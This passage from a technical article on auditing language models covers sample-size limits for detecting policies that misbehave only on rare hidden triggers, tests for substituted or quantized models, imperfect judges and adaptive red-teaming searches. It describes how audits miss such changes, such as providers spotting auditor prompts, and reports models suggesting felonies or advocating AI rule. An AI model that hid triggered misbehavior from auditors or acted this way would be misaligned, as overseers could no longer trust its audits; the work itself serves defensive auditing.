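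The test needs so few samples because it compares only part of the distribution. The expected value of its statistic is the sum, over positions, of the squared differences in token frequencies, so the test cannot distinguish two policies that have the same token frequencies at every position but combine the tokens differently. Suppose a safe policy answers "take aspirin" or "avoid bleach" with equal probability, and an unsafe one answers "take bleach" or "avoid aspirin" with equal probability. The statistic is zero on average, so the test cannot tell these policies apart with any number of samples.

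Later work found that the test can miss the kinds of change it was built to detect. Gao and colleagues had already seen low power against 16-bit versions of the models. When they compared characters instead of tokens, as customers of commercial services often must, power against an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B was only 7%. Cai and colleagues found power below 20% against 8-bit versions of smaller models, and usually near 5%, no better than flagging at random. With larger models, power fell when the provider used the 8-bit version for only a fraction of requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* compared three tests, including one based on MMD, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models.

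These are failures for a customer who has paid for the full model. An auditor looking for misalignment might prefer a test that does not flag 8-bit weights, but only if it still detects harmful changes, which none of these experiments measured.

### Querying one token at a time

Coincidences are rare because the auditor has no control over which output appears, but some forms of access provide that control. In the rest of this section, n is the length of an output in tokens, not the number of samples, and K is the largest number of possible next tokens at any point.

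A prefix query fixes the beginning of an answer and samples the next token from the policy. A coordinate query fixes every token except one, which may be in the middle, and samples the missing token. Either query has at most K possible results, so repeats are common.

*Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that takes about n/d queries, where d is the smallest KL divergence D(P1‖P0) that the auditor wants to detect. For n = 100 and d = 0.02 nats, this is about 5,000 queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. By Pinsker's inequality, this value of d covers every policy at a distance of 0.1 or more. With K = 20, general identity testing would take about 10⁶⁷ samples.

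The test works by finding the difference at a single position. The auditor draws a complete output from the audited policy, picks a position at random, keeps all the other tokens fixed and checks whether the audited policy fills the gap as P0 would. This succeeds if the reference satisfies an inequality called approximate tensorization of entropy:

D(P1‖P0) ≤ C · Σᵢ E[ D(P1(yᵢ | all other tokens) ‖ P0(yᵢ | all other tokens)) ]

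for every possible P1, with a constant C that is not too large. If the policies differ overall, they must then differ noticeably at an average position. When the tokens of the reference are independent of each other, C is 1. The test also requires the reference to give every token at least some minimum probability in every context. Blanca and colleagues prove that no test based on coordinate queries can do better than n/d by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

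The inequality can fail for ordinary language. Suppose a safe policy answers in French half the time and in English half the time, and an updated policy answers in French 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.37 nats. A coordinate query, which fixes all the tokens except one, would almost never reveal the change, because the fixed tokens already determine the language and both policies fill the gap in the same way. Asking for the first token would reveal the change at once.

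Blanca and colleagues study the antiferromagnetic Ising model, a physics model in which neighboring sites tend to take opposite values. They show that when the correlations are too strong for the inequality to hold, no efficient test exists unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe.

Prefix queries suit language models better, because the models write from left to right and the chain rule for KL divergence holds for any policy. An auditor can make such queries whenever a service lets the user supply the start of the answer. Measuring small probabilities by repetition remains difficult. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2026) gives a method that estimates the probability of one string of n binary symbols to within a factor of 1 ± ε, using on the order of n²/ε² prefix queries, and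 proves that no method can use substantially fewer. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million queries for one string.

### Reading token probabilities

Many programs that run language models can report the probability of every possible next token. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) work out how much this reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the total variation distance between two policies to within an error of τ, with 90% probability. The table gives the number of queries up to constant and logarithmic factors.

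| What a prefix query returns | Queries | n = 100, K = 20, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/τ² | 20 million |
| All probabilities, with relative noise σ = 0.019 | (n + n²σ²)/τ² | 10,400 |
| All probabilities, exactly | n/τ² | 10,000 |

K = 20 is realistic because developers often restrict a model to its 20 most likely tokens at each step. Without that restriction, K would be the vocabulary size, which is 151,643 for the Qwen models that Price and colleagues used. Testing with sampled tokens would then require about 1.5 × 10¹¹ queries.

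The method for exact probabilities rests on the identity

distance = average over y drawn from P1 of max{0, 1 − P0(y)/P1(y)}.

The auditor draws an output from the audited policy, multiplies the output's token probabilities under each policy to get its overall probability, and computes the term on the right. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so an average over 150 sampled outputs is within 0.1 of the true distance at least 90% of the time, regardless of how many outputs are possible.

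An auditor who sees only sampled tokens has to estimate each of those probabilities by repeatedly requesting the next token after the same beginning. The errors at different positions accumulate, so each of the n positions needs about nK repetitions. Price and colleagues reduce the total by combining many rough estimates with a few precise ones. They also prove that any method based on sampled tokens needs at least about nK/(τ² log K) queries, or 67,000 in the example. The true requirement may therefore be well below 20 million, but it is still several times the requirement with exact probabilities.

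In a simulation with a known answer, reaching an error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities. Sampling was even less efficient on real text, because a typical 500-token answer contained at least one token with a probability below 0.1%, and estimating such a probability takes thousands of repetitions. When Price and colleagues tried a simple version of the method on two real systems, 250,000 repetitions per answer gave a distance of 0.16 instead of the correct 0.586.

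Measuring the distance also makes the test tolerant with little extra work. An auditor who can estimate the distance to within 0.02 can tell a policy at distance 0.05 from one at distance 0.1 by comparing the estimate with a threshold. The k/log k barrier applies to auditors who see only samples.

Only some providers give auditors these probabilities. Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 services in March 2025 and found that four returned no probabilities. The other seven returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens, and two of those for only one token. A dishonest provider could also recognize an auditor's prompts and return genuine probabilities only for those. Even an honest provider's probabilities can be misleading. Price and colleagues found that one program's built-in scoring function gave zero probability to 37% of the answers the same program had just written, because scoring and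 writing used different computations.

Some auditors can compute probabilities under the reference model but not under the audited one. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents a tool for this case, called Anubis, that tests whether a set of code samples came from a particular model. Anubis sorts the samples into buckets by their probability under the reference, with each bucket covering a factor of two. This reduces 10⁴⁷ possible outputs to about 160 buckets. It compares how often samples fall into each bucket, then looks for differences within buckets.

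With about 2,000 samples, Anubis reliably separated sets written mostly by the reference model from sets written mostly by another, if the two shares differed by at least 70 percentage points. The sample size in the underlying theorem still grows with √k, so in practice the method isn't guaranteed to detect differences within a bucket. A policy that replaced safe answers with equally probable unsafe ones would leave the bucket counts unchanged.

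### When a harmless change is the larger one

An auditor who can measure distance accurately must still decide how much distance to allow. Price and colleagues measured a distance of 0.586 between vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, when both ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights. Each program wrote 512 answers of 500 tokens to a request for a story about a robot learning to paint. Given one answer and its probabilities under both programs, the best test for identifying which program wrote it has error rates α and β that sum to about 0.41.

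The difference comes from rounding and similar details of computation. On tokens that both programs allowed, the log-probabilities typically differed by about 0.05, which gives a KL divergence of roughly 0.0013 nats per token, or 0.65 nats over 500 tokens. About half of the measured distance came from answers containing a token that one program allowed and the other excluded. Such a token makes the KL divergence infinite, so even switching between two programs can exceed any KL budget.

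The distance also depended on conditions unrelated to safety. It was 0.37 for a programming task. For the story, it rose to 0.86 when the programs chose among the five most likely tokens and fell to 0.45 when they chose among 100. Changing how many answers the programs scored at once lowered the estimate from 0.586 to 0.363.

A misaligned policy can be much closer to the reference than this. The earlier example of a policy that misbehaves on one input in 500 has a distance of 0.002. An auditor who sets a tolerance based on distance alone cannot accept the switch from vLLM to SGLang and still flag that policy. The auditor needs to specify which kinds of change to tolerate.

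An auditor who tries to avoid flagging a harmless update by using prompts on unrelated topics may still detect it. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and then ran the model equality test on Wikipedia prompts. After only one pass through the examples, the test flagged the model more than half the time.

One remedy is to list the acceptable versions and flag a policy only if it differs from all of them. When Gao and colleagues tested commercial endpoints, they accepted both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of each model. They ran a separate test against each version and flagged an endpoint only if both tests did. The false alarm rate stays below α, because an endpoint serving an accepted version is rarely flagged by the test against that version. However, this procedure has lower power, since an endpoint serving anything else is caught only if both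 tests flag it.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, extends this to the many ways honest companies run the same model. They choose different temperatures (how random the model's choices are), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts, mostly without telling customers. The paper treated 16 to 19 configurations as acceptable, depending on the model and the type of request. When it recalibrated the rank-based test and the model equality test to pass all of these, both had a 0% detection rate against a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with a related model.

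The paper's own method uses the fact that an honest setting affects all the answers, while a substitute model affects only the ones it writes. It scores each answer by how surprising it is under the advertised model, in standard deviations from what that model is expected to produce. It then adjusts a single temperature until the scores average zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if this count is higher than any acceptable configuration would normally produce.

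On each of 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst on an older release of the same model, running on its developer's platform with default settings. It never detected that release at a 10% substitution rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. When a different company served the same release, the method detected it 69% of the time at a 10% substitution rate.

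An audit for misalignment starts with less information, because nobody can list every acceptable update to a model that is still under development, whereas a company can list the configurations in which it serves a fixed model. A policy trained from the safe one may also write answers that are at least as likely under the safe model as the safe model's own answers. To distinguish such a policy from a benign update, the auditor has to specify which behaviors matter and measure those, and will miss changes in other behaviors.

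## Deviations confined to rare inputs

Suppose the auditor has chosen one harmful behavior to look for. The safe policy never shows it, while the unsafe policy shows it on every trigger input and otherwise behaves identically. The auditor draws inputs at random from the audit distribution, so each is a trigger input with probability ε, the trigger mass. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

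### The 1/ε law

A random input misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. An auditor who flags the policy at the first harmful output has this miss rate and no false alarms. Setting the miss rate equal to β and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/β) / [−ln(1 − ε)] ≈ ln(1/β) / ε.

For a 5% miss rate, ln(1/β) is 2.996, so the audit takes about 3/ε samples.

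Better analysis of the outputs cannot reduce the number of samples the audit needs. Both policies produce the same data until a trigger input comes up, so α + β is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ for every test, however extreme the triggered behavior is. The audit can use fewer samples only if its inputs are more likely to be triggers.

| Trigger mass ε | Samples for a 5% miss rate | Samples for a 0.1% miss rate | Chance that 10,000 samples contain no trigger |
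|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 688 | practically zero |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 6,905 | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 69,075 | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 690,773 | 90% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 | 99% |

An audit needs only 2.3 times as many samples to lower its miss rate fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, but it needs ten times as many to detect a trigger that is ten times rarer.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight public evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to detect a failure rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, has too few to detect a rate of 0.1%. A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, 59% of the time.

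### The rule of three

The same formula tells an auditor what a clean record means. A policy with trigger mass ε produces n harmless outputs in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the auditor rules out every ε for which this probability is below 5%, the values that remain satisfy

ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is best known from medicine, where a treatment may have complications that no patient has yet suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero observed events do not imply zero risk. For an AdvBench run with no failures, Kaur gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

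The 95% refers to the method. Whatever the true rate is, at most 5% of audits will produce a bound below it. The probability that a particular policy's true rate is below its bound also depends on how likely unsafe policies were before the audit.

The rule requires an exact failure count and a denominator, which published results don't always include. A reported "0%" could mean zero failures in 20 trials, which gives a bound of 14%, or four failures in 1,000 trials, rounded down, which gives a bound of 0.9%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% result without a denominator or a rounding convention does not establish a count of zero. A stated denominator may also not be the number of individual attempts. In one Anthropic result, the denominator is the number of tasks, each tried up to 30 times.

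### From the audit to a deployment

Suppose a vendor then answers a billion queries drawn from the same distribution as the audit inputs. The bound on ε becomes a bound on the expected number of failures:

| Clean audit samples | 95% upper bound on ε | Expected failures in a billion queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
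| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The audit would need three times as many samples as the deployment has inputs to bound the expected number of deployment failures at one. Establishing the same bound with fewer samples requires extra assumptions to extrapolate below the observed failure rate.

Kaur notes that if users' inputs differ from the auditor's, a clean audit record places no limit on the failure rate in use, because a trigger can be very rare among audit inputs and common among real ones. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

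The calculation also changes when harm requires several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that can complete a dangerous task only by passing k milestones in order. The auditor tests each milestone separately and never sees the agent pass one. Let p be the probability that an attempt at a milestone succeeds, and suppose the deployed agent gets B attempts in total. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, it completes the task with probability about B · pᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the probability is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which can be far larger.

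If an auditor tests each of four milestones ten times and the agent fails every test, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. This holds for up to 169 attempts in the first case but only 10 in the second. It also requires p to limit the chance of success after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in a fraction r of deployments and fail in the rest. Multiplying the success rates from single tests then gives a probability of r² for two milestones in a row, but the true probability is r.

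### New inputs or repeated samples

A trigger input may set off the harmful behavior only some of the time. If it does so with probability q, one response to a random input is harmful with probability εq, and the audit needs about ln(1/β)/(εq) samples. The auditor can also ask for several responses to each input. With m inputs and r responses to each, the miss rate is

[1 − ε(1 − (1 − q)ʳ)]ᵐ.

For ε = 0.001, q = 10% and a 5% miss rate, this gives:

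| Responses per input | Inputs | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 5 | 7,314 | 36,570 |
| 10 | 4,598 | 45,980 |
| 30 | 3,127 | 93,810 |

Sampling one response per input is always the best use of a fixed number of responses. The expected number of harmful outputs is the same however the auditor divides the responses among inputs, but sampling the same input repeatedly concentrates the harmful outputs on fewer inputs, so the auditor is more likely to see none.

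Repeats can still be worthwhile when new inputs are expensive. If writing a prompt costs as much as ten responses, the cheapest design in this example uses 11 responses per prompt and costs 72% less than one response per prompt. Repeats are also the only option once the auditor has used every available prompt. But no number of repeats will help if the collection contains no trigger input, and at ε = 0.001 a collection of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none.

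Epidemiologists face a similar choice when they sample herds and then animals within each herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual correction, which multiplies the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of animals per herd and ρ measures how similar animals in the same herd are. In the example above, ρ is about equal to q, so ten responses per input give a design effect of 1.9. The true factor is 1.5. The two differ because the correction is based on variance and only approximates the chance of seeing no deviations.

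The same problem arises when an auditor generates many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which would make AdvBench's 520 prompts about as informative as 150 independent ones.

Experiments on ordinary benchmarks also support using new inputs rather than repeating old ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines how to divide a budget among questions, rewordings and repeats when estimating a model's accuracy. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper recommends using all the available questions before adding rewordings. This result applies to estimating average accuracy, and repeats have a different use for an auditor who wants to know which inputs are dangerous.

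Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from five to 150 added about 800,000 responses. This barely changed the share of responses that were unsafe, which went from 7.50% to 7.54%, but it doubled the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response, from 771 to 1,554.

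Some of that increase may be due to errors by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 checked responses. If a judge mislabels one harmless response in 1,000, it will label at least one of 150 responses unsafe for 14% of prompts whose responses are all harmless.

Whichever design auditors choose, they have to state what they are counting. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, lists four failures among 328 prompts, with five responses to each, but not how many of the 1,640 responses failed, so readers cannot work out the failure rate a user would experience. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adds that even repeated responses to the same prompt may not be fully independent, because conditions on the provider's servers can affect several at once. Error bars that assume independence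 may therefore be too narrow.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose that the judge labels a harmless output "harmful" with probability f, the false positive rate, but still catches every harmful one. The safe policy receives a "harmful" label at rate f and the unsafe policy at rate f + ε(1 − f). A single label no longer proves anything, so the auditor has to compare two nearly equal rates. When f is small but well above ε, the normal approximation for 5% errors becomes

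n ≈ 4 · 1.645² · f/ε² ≈ 10.8 f/ε².

The sample size now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For ε = 0.001, it depends on the judge as follows:

| False positive rate f | Samples for 5% errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 5,700 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 |
| 1% | 115,000 |
| 10% | 1.2 million |

An audit therefore needs 38 times as many samples if its judge is right about 99% of harmless outputs. If the trigger is ten times rarer, the same judge raises the requirement from 30,000 samples to 11 million.

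Missed failures matter less than false positives. If the judge catches only a share s of harmful outputs, s · ε replaces ε. If it catches half of them, the required sample size doubles when f is zero and roughly quadruples when false positives dominate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, finds the same imbalance in estimates of how common violations are. When 0.1% of items violate a policy and f is also 0.1%, about half of the detected violations are false.

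These figures assume the auditor knows f exactly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a procedure that estimates f and s from a small set of human-labeled outputs. To test whether the true failure rate exceeds a limit L, the auditor compares the rate at which the judge flags outputs with f + (s − f) · L. This set must be large if failures are rare. With 1,000 harmless examples and a false positive rate near 1%, the standard error of f is 0.3 percentage points, three times the 0.1-point difference the auditor is trying to detect.

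When an automated judge flags nothing, its 0% rate sets no limit on the true failure rate unless human labels have been used to measure s, the share of failures the judge catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge for customer-service agents that caught about a fifth of the known types of failure and flagged nothing in one data set. If s is known, n outputs without an alarm give an upper bound of 3/(s · n) on the failure rate, which is five times the usual bound when s is 20%.

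### Reviewing the flagged outputs

An auditor can reduce false positives by having a more careful judge review every flagged output. In the example with ε = 0.001 and f = 1%, the auditor collects 2,995 samples. The first judge flags about 30 harmless outputs and, if the policy is unsafe, about three harmful ones. If a person reviews these 33 outputs without making mistakes, the audit needs 2,995 samples instead of 115,000. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, the combined false positive rate is 0.01%, and the audit needs about 5,700 samples.

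Veterinary authorities use this method to declare a region free of a disease. They choose a low prevalence to rule out and test enough animals to detect an infection at that level (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). Their calculations usually assume no false positives, because investigators follow up every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it. Meletis and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail where the disease is common or nobody does confirmatory tests.

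The audit needs about 3f/ε reviews, which is manageable even for quite rare triggers. At ε = 10⁻⁵ and f = 1%, an auditor would review about 3,000 of 300,000 outputs. Without review, the audit would take about 1.1 billion samples. But a second judge cannot catch harmful outputs that the first one missed. If each judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs it sees, together they catch 81%. At ε = 0.001, the audit then needs about 3,700 samples.

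### When ordinary inputs also produce failures

Review cannot remove real failures by the safe policy. If the safe policy produces the harmful behavior in 1% of outputs, that rate replaces f in the formula, and the audit again needs about 115,000 samples.

In that case, the auditor can retest the inputs that failed. If ordinary failures are random and could happen on any input, they will recur only 1% of the time, whereas a trigger input with q = 1 will fail every time. Sampling two more responses to each of the about 33 suspicious inputs adds only about 66 responses, and the chance that at least one ordinary input fails all three times is about 0.3%.

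Real failures are less evenly spread across prompts. If every prompt in the Qwen experiment had failed 7.5% of the time, about 32% would have failed at least once in five responses, but only 14% did. Some ordinary inputs therefore fail repeatedly, so repeated failure does not prove that the auditor has found a hidden trigger.

Sampling the same input repeatedly helps most when a trigger makes failure only somewhat more likely. Suppose a fraction ε = 0.001 of inputs are triggers, and the policy responds harmfully to 10% of ordinary inputs and 20% of trigger inputs. With one response per input, the auditor would have to distinguish a 10% failure rate from 10.01%, which takes about 97 million samples. *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (Malloy, Tang and Nowak, 2012) shows that finding a single trigger input takes at least about 1/(ε · D) samples on average, where D is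 the KL divergence of the response distribution for an ordinary input from that for a trigger input. Here D is 0.037 nats, so the minimum average is about 27,000 samples.

An auditor can come within a constant factor of this minimum by running a sequential test on each input. The auditor keeps sampling responses to an input while they favor the hypothesis that it is a trigger, and moves to the next input as soon as they favor the alternative. The auditor uses most of the samples to find a trigger input and few to confirm it.

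Malloy and colleagues show that repeating every input the same number of times increases the number of samples needed by a factor of at least about ln(1/ε). *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) shows that with only a few repeats per input, the total number of samples grows with 1/ε², as it does with a faulty judge. The advice to prefer new inputs therefore applies only when one harmful output is conclusive. Otherwise, the auditor should repeat the inputs that look suspicious.

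### IRIS and the two regimes in practice

IRIS, the gateway audit by Zhang and colleagues, shows both kinds of growth when it looks for dilution, in which another model's answers replace a fraction ε of the advertised model's. IRIS repeatedly asks for random digits or coin flips, because each language model has its own biases in producing them. A classifier scores how atypical each reply is of the advertised model, and replies that score above a threshold count as "tells". The advertised model's tell rate corresponds to f, and the substitute's corresponds to s.

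If the advertised model almost never produces a tell, one tell is enough, and the audit takes about ln(1/β)/(s · ε) queries for a miss rate of β. With ε = 10% and s = 50%, a 5% miss rate takes 60 queries. If the two models' replies are too similar for such a tell to exist, the number of queries grows as 1/ε². Across pairs of commercial models, ranking a diluted service as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time took a median of about 64 queries at ε = 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, in proportion to 1/ε.

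However, ranking two services does not control the false alarm rate. To flag a service after one tell in m queries and keep that rate at 5%, the auditor must know that the advertised model's tell rate is below 0.05/m. By the rule of three, 1,000 reference replies without a tell allow an audit of at most 16 queries, and 10,000 allow 166.

The main experiment therefore used a test that compares tell rates, which needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. Zhang and colleagues mixed replies from 17 models in all 272 ordered pairs and ran audits of 80 queries. For 218 pairs, the average power was 0.85 when the substitute wrote 30% of the replies, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. Power fell to 0.30 when the substitute wrote 10% of the replies and to 0.11 when it wrote 5%. The false positive rate varied widely between pairs and reached 56% in the worst case.

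The researchers had set aside the other 54 pairs in advance because the two tell rates were too close. Some of these pairs contained related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3 or models from the GPT-4 series. In others, the advertised model's replies were not distinctive enough for a substitute to stand out. Across all 272 pairs, the test reached 95% power for only about half at a 30% replacement rate.

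In IRIS, the auditor sets the sample size before querying the suspect service. The auditor first runs a pilot, collecting labeled replies from the advertised model and from likely substitutes. The auditor uses these replies to estimate tell rates at several thresholds, calculates how many queries each threshold would need for the desired error rates, and chooses the plan that needs the fewest. In a test with a target power of 90% at ε = 30%, the plans averaged 112 queries. Average power was only 73%, and 18% of the feasible pairs reached the target, mainly because the estimates for each pair were based on about 33 replies.

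IRIS tests which model is answering, not whether that model is misaligned. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in numerical precision and software. A misaligned copy of the advertised model might produce random digits the same way the original does. Repeating the requests for digits would not expose a hidden trigger unless one happened to activate it.

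## Searching for failures: adaptive audits and red-teaming budgets

An auditor who draws inputs at random needs about 3/ε samples for a 95% chance of reaching a trigger. Red-teamers try to do better by using the policy's earlier answers to choose what to ask next. How much this helps depends on whether the answers to ordinary inputs contain any clue about where the failures are.

### One trigger among M candidates

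In the worst case, the auditor has no clues about which inputs trigger misbehavior. Suppose the unsafe policy misbehaves on exactly one of M possible inputs, each equally likely to be the trigger, and answers the others as a safe policy would. Shihab and colleagues analyze a general version of this problem, in which the auditor must work out which of M candidate policies is deployed. Each query returns the policy's full distribution of answers to one input, so the auditor never has to repeat a question. For each input, all but at most b of the candidates give the same background answer. In the single-trigger example, b is 1.

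After n queries, the auditor names the right policy with probability at most

(nb + 1) / M.

To prove this, consider an auditor who receives only background answers. These answers are predictable, so the auditor's questions form a fixed list of n inputs. Each question can expose at most b candidates, so the list can expose at most nb. The deployed policy is among them with probability at most nb/M, in which case the auditor may identify it. Otherwise, at least M − nb candidates would all have given the same answers, and the auditor can only guess. Guessing adds at most 1/M to the probability of success. Choosing questions at random doesn't help, because a random mixture of strategies cannot do better than the best strategy in it.

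With b = 1 and 1,024 candidates, a 90% chance of success takes 921 queries. The branching environment described earlier, where each policy acts unusually only on its own branch, is such a case. Every action there earns the same reward, so all M policies get the same score and the auditor has to check the branches one by one.

The same argument applies to an auditor who only wants to tell a safe policy from an unsafe one. If the safe policy gives the background answer everywhere, n queries cannot bring α + β below 1 − nb/M. With 1,024 possible triggers, reducing that sum to 5% takes 973 queries, compared with 3,067 for random sampling with replacement. Without clues, choosing the inputs therefore reduces the number of queries only by a factor of about three, entirely by avoiding repeats.

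### When one answer is not conclusive

The search takes longer if the trigger only changes the odds of an unwanted answer. Let p0 be the distribution of a safe policy's answers to any candidate trigger, and p1 the distribution of the unsafe policy's answers to its real trigger. Shihab and colleagues prove that reliable detection takes on the order of M/D(p0‖p1) samples, even if the auditor chooses each input after seeing all the earlier answers:

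1. If candidate i is the trigger and the auditor spends Nᵢ samples on it, the KL divergence from the safe transcript to the unsafe one is, as before, E[Nᵢ] · D(p0‖p1), with the expectation taken under the safe policy.
2. The auditor doesn't know i, so the alternative to the safe policy is an equal mixture of the M unsafe ones. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence from the safe transcript to this mixture is at most the average of the M separate divergences.
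3. The counts Nᵢ add up to at most n, so that average is at most n · D(p0‖p1)/M.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the safe transcript and the mixture is at most √(n · D(p0‖p1)/(2M)). The sum α + β is at least 1 minus this distance.

Adaptive choice does not help at the third step. An auditor can sample some candidates more only by sampling others less, and a safe policy's answers provide no basis for favoring the right one.

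Suppose the safe policy gives the unwanted answer half the time, and the unsafe policy gives it 60% of the time on its trigger. An auditor who knows the trigger needs about 265 samples to keep both error rates, α and β, at 5%. If the auditor must search 1,024 candidate triggers, bringing α + β down to 0.1 takes at least 81,000 samples. When a single answer is conclusive, D(p0‖p1) can be infinite, which makes this bound useless, but the counting argument still applies.

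The formula gives the minimum number of samples, and simple methods need more. If an auditor tests each of M candidate inputs equally often and looks at the most suspicious result, any of the M can produce a false alarm. Guarding against this multiplies the number of samples by roughly ln M, or about seven for 1,024 candidates. The sequential method described earlier avoids most of this increase by dropping unpromising inputs early.

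Shihab and colleagues also applied the formula to policies that steer a simulated robot through a maze, where the trigger could be in any of 160 places. A slight change in the robot's movement carried 0.02 nats per sample, so the minimum was on the order of 8,000 samples. A change five times as large carried 0.5 nats per sample, which lowered the minimum to about 320.

### Many policies, few queries

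A large number of possible policies does not by itself make an audit hard. Shihab and colleagues show this with an 8 × 8 grid of squares, which a policy must cross from one corner to the opposite one by a shortest route. There are 3,432 such routes, but the auditor can identify the policy's route with 14 queries by asking for its move at each square it reaches, beginning with the first. Half of the routes begin by going right and half by going down, so the first answer rules out 1,716 candidates. Each query has only two possible answers, so no method could tell all the routes apart in fewer than 12 queries.

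Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, find a similar distinction in audits that estimate how differently a model treats groups of people. Their bounds depend on a "star number", the number of cases that a model of the assumed type could treat unusually one at a time while handling the rest normally. Each case is a combination of people from different groups. The required number of queries is at least proportional to the smaller of the star number and 1/(2e), where e is the error the auditor tolerates in the estimate. When the star number is small, the number of queries their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/e.

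If an auditor knows, for example, that a lending model approves everyone above some income cutoff, ten queries can locate the cutoff among 1,000 income levels, because each answer halves the remaining range. If the model might instead reject any one small group of applicants for no visible reason, the auditor has to check the groups one by one.

An auditor cannot compute b or a star number for a language model, because nobody can write down the full range of policies that training might produce. Auditors have to test by experiment whether the model's failures leave clues.

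### Near-misses and prior knowledge

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each input, such as whether it is in Chinese and whether it asks for a list, giving 1,024 combinations. If the policy fails on only one combination, the auditor has to try nearly all of them. But if each feature that matches the failing combination makes the answer a little more harmful, the auditor can start anywhere, change one feature at a time and keep the changes that increase harmfulness. If the auditor can measure harmfulness exactly, eleven queries are enough to identify the failing combination.

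Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, built a search that works in this way. It looks for categories of queries, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, that lead a model to violate a stated principle. One language model proposes categories, another writes realistic queries within them, and a third model scores how badly each answer violates the principle. Their more query-efficient algorithm then repeats two steps:

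- A language model reads the five highest-scoring queries so far and describes what they have in common.
- The algorithm tries new queries that share all or some of those features, along with queries from random categories, and keeps the five best.

Rahn and colleagues compared this algorithm, and another based on reinforcement learning, with sampling categories at random. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the model under test, enough for random sampling to try 6,400 categories at 16 queries each. Both searches found worse violations than random sampling in every setting. For the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the worst category each method found for Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 2.9 with random sampling, 10.9 with the algorithm and 11.7 with reinforcement learning. The scores have no natural unit, so they can't be used to calculate how many times more often the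 model failed.

Some of the failures came from ordinary requests. When users asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested felonies such as staging accidents for insurance money. In their summary for Anthropic's research blog, Rahn and colleagues note that features of a prompt interact. For example, a question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce talk of AI ruling humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The search could follow near-misses to find these failures, but a deliberately planted trigger may have none.

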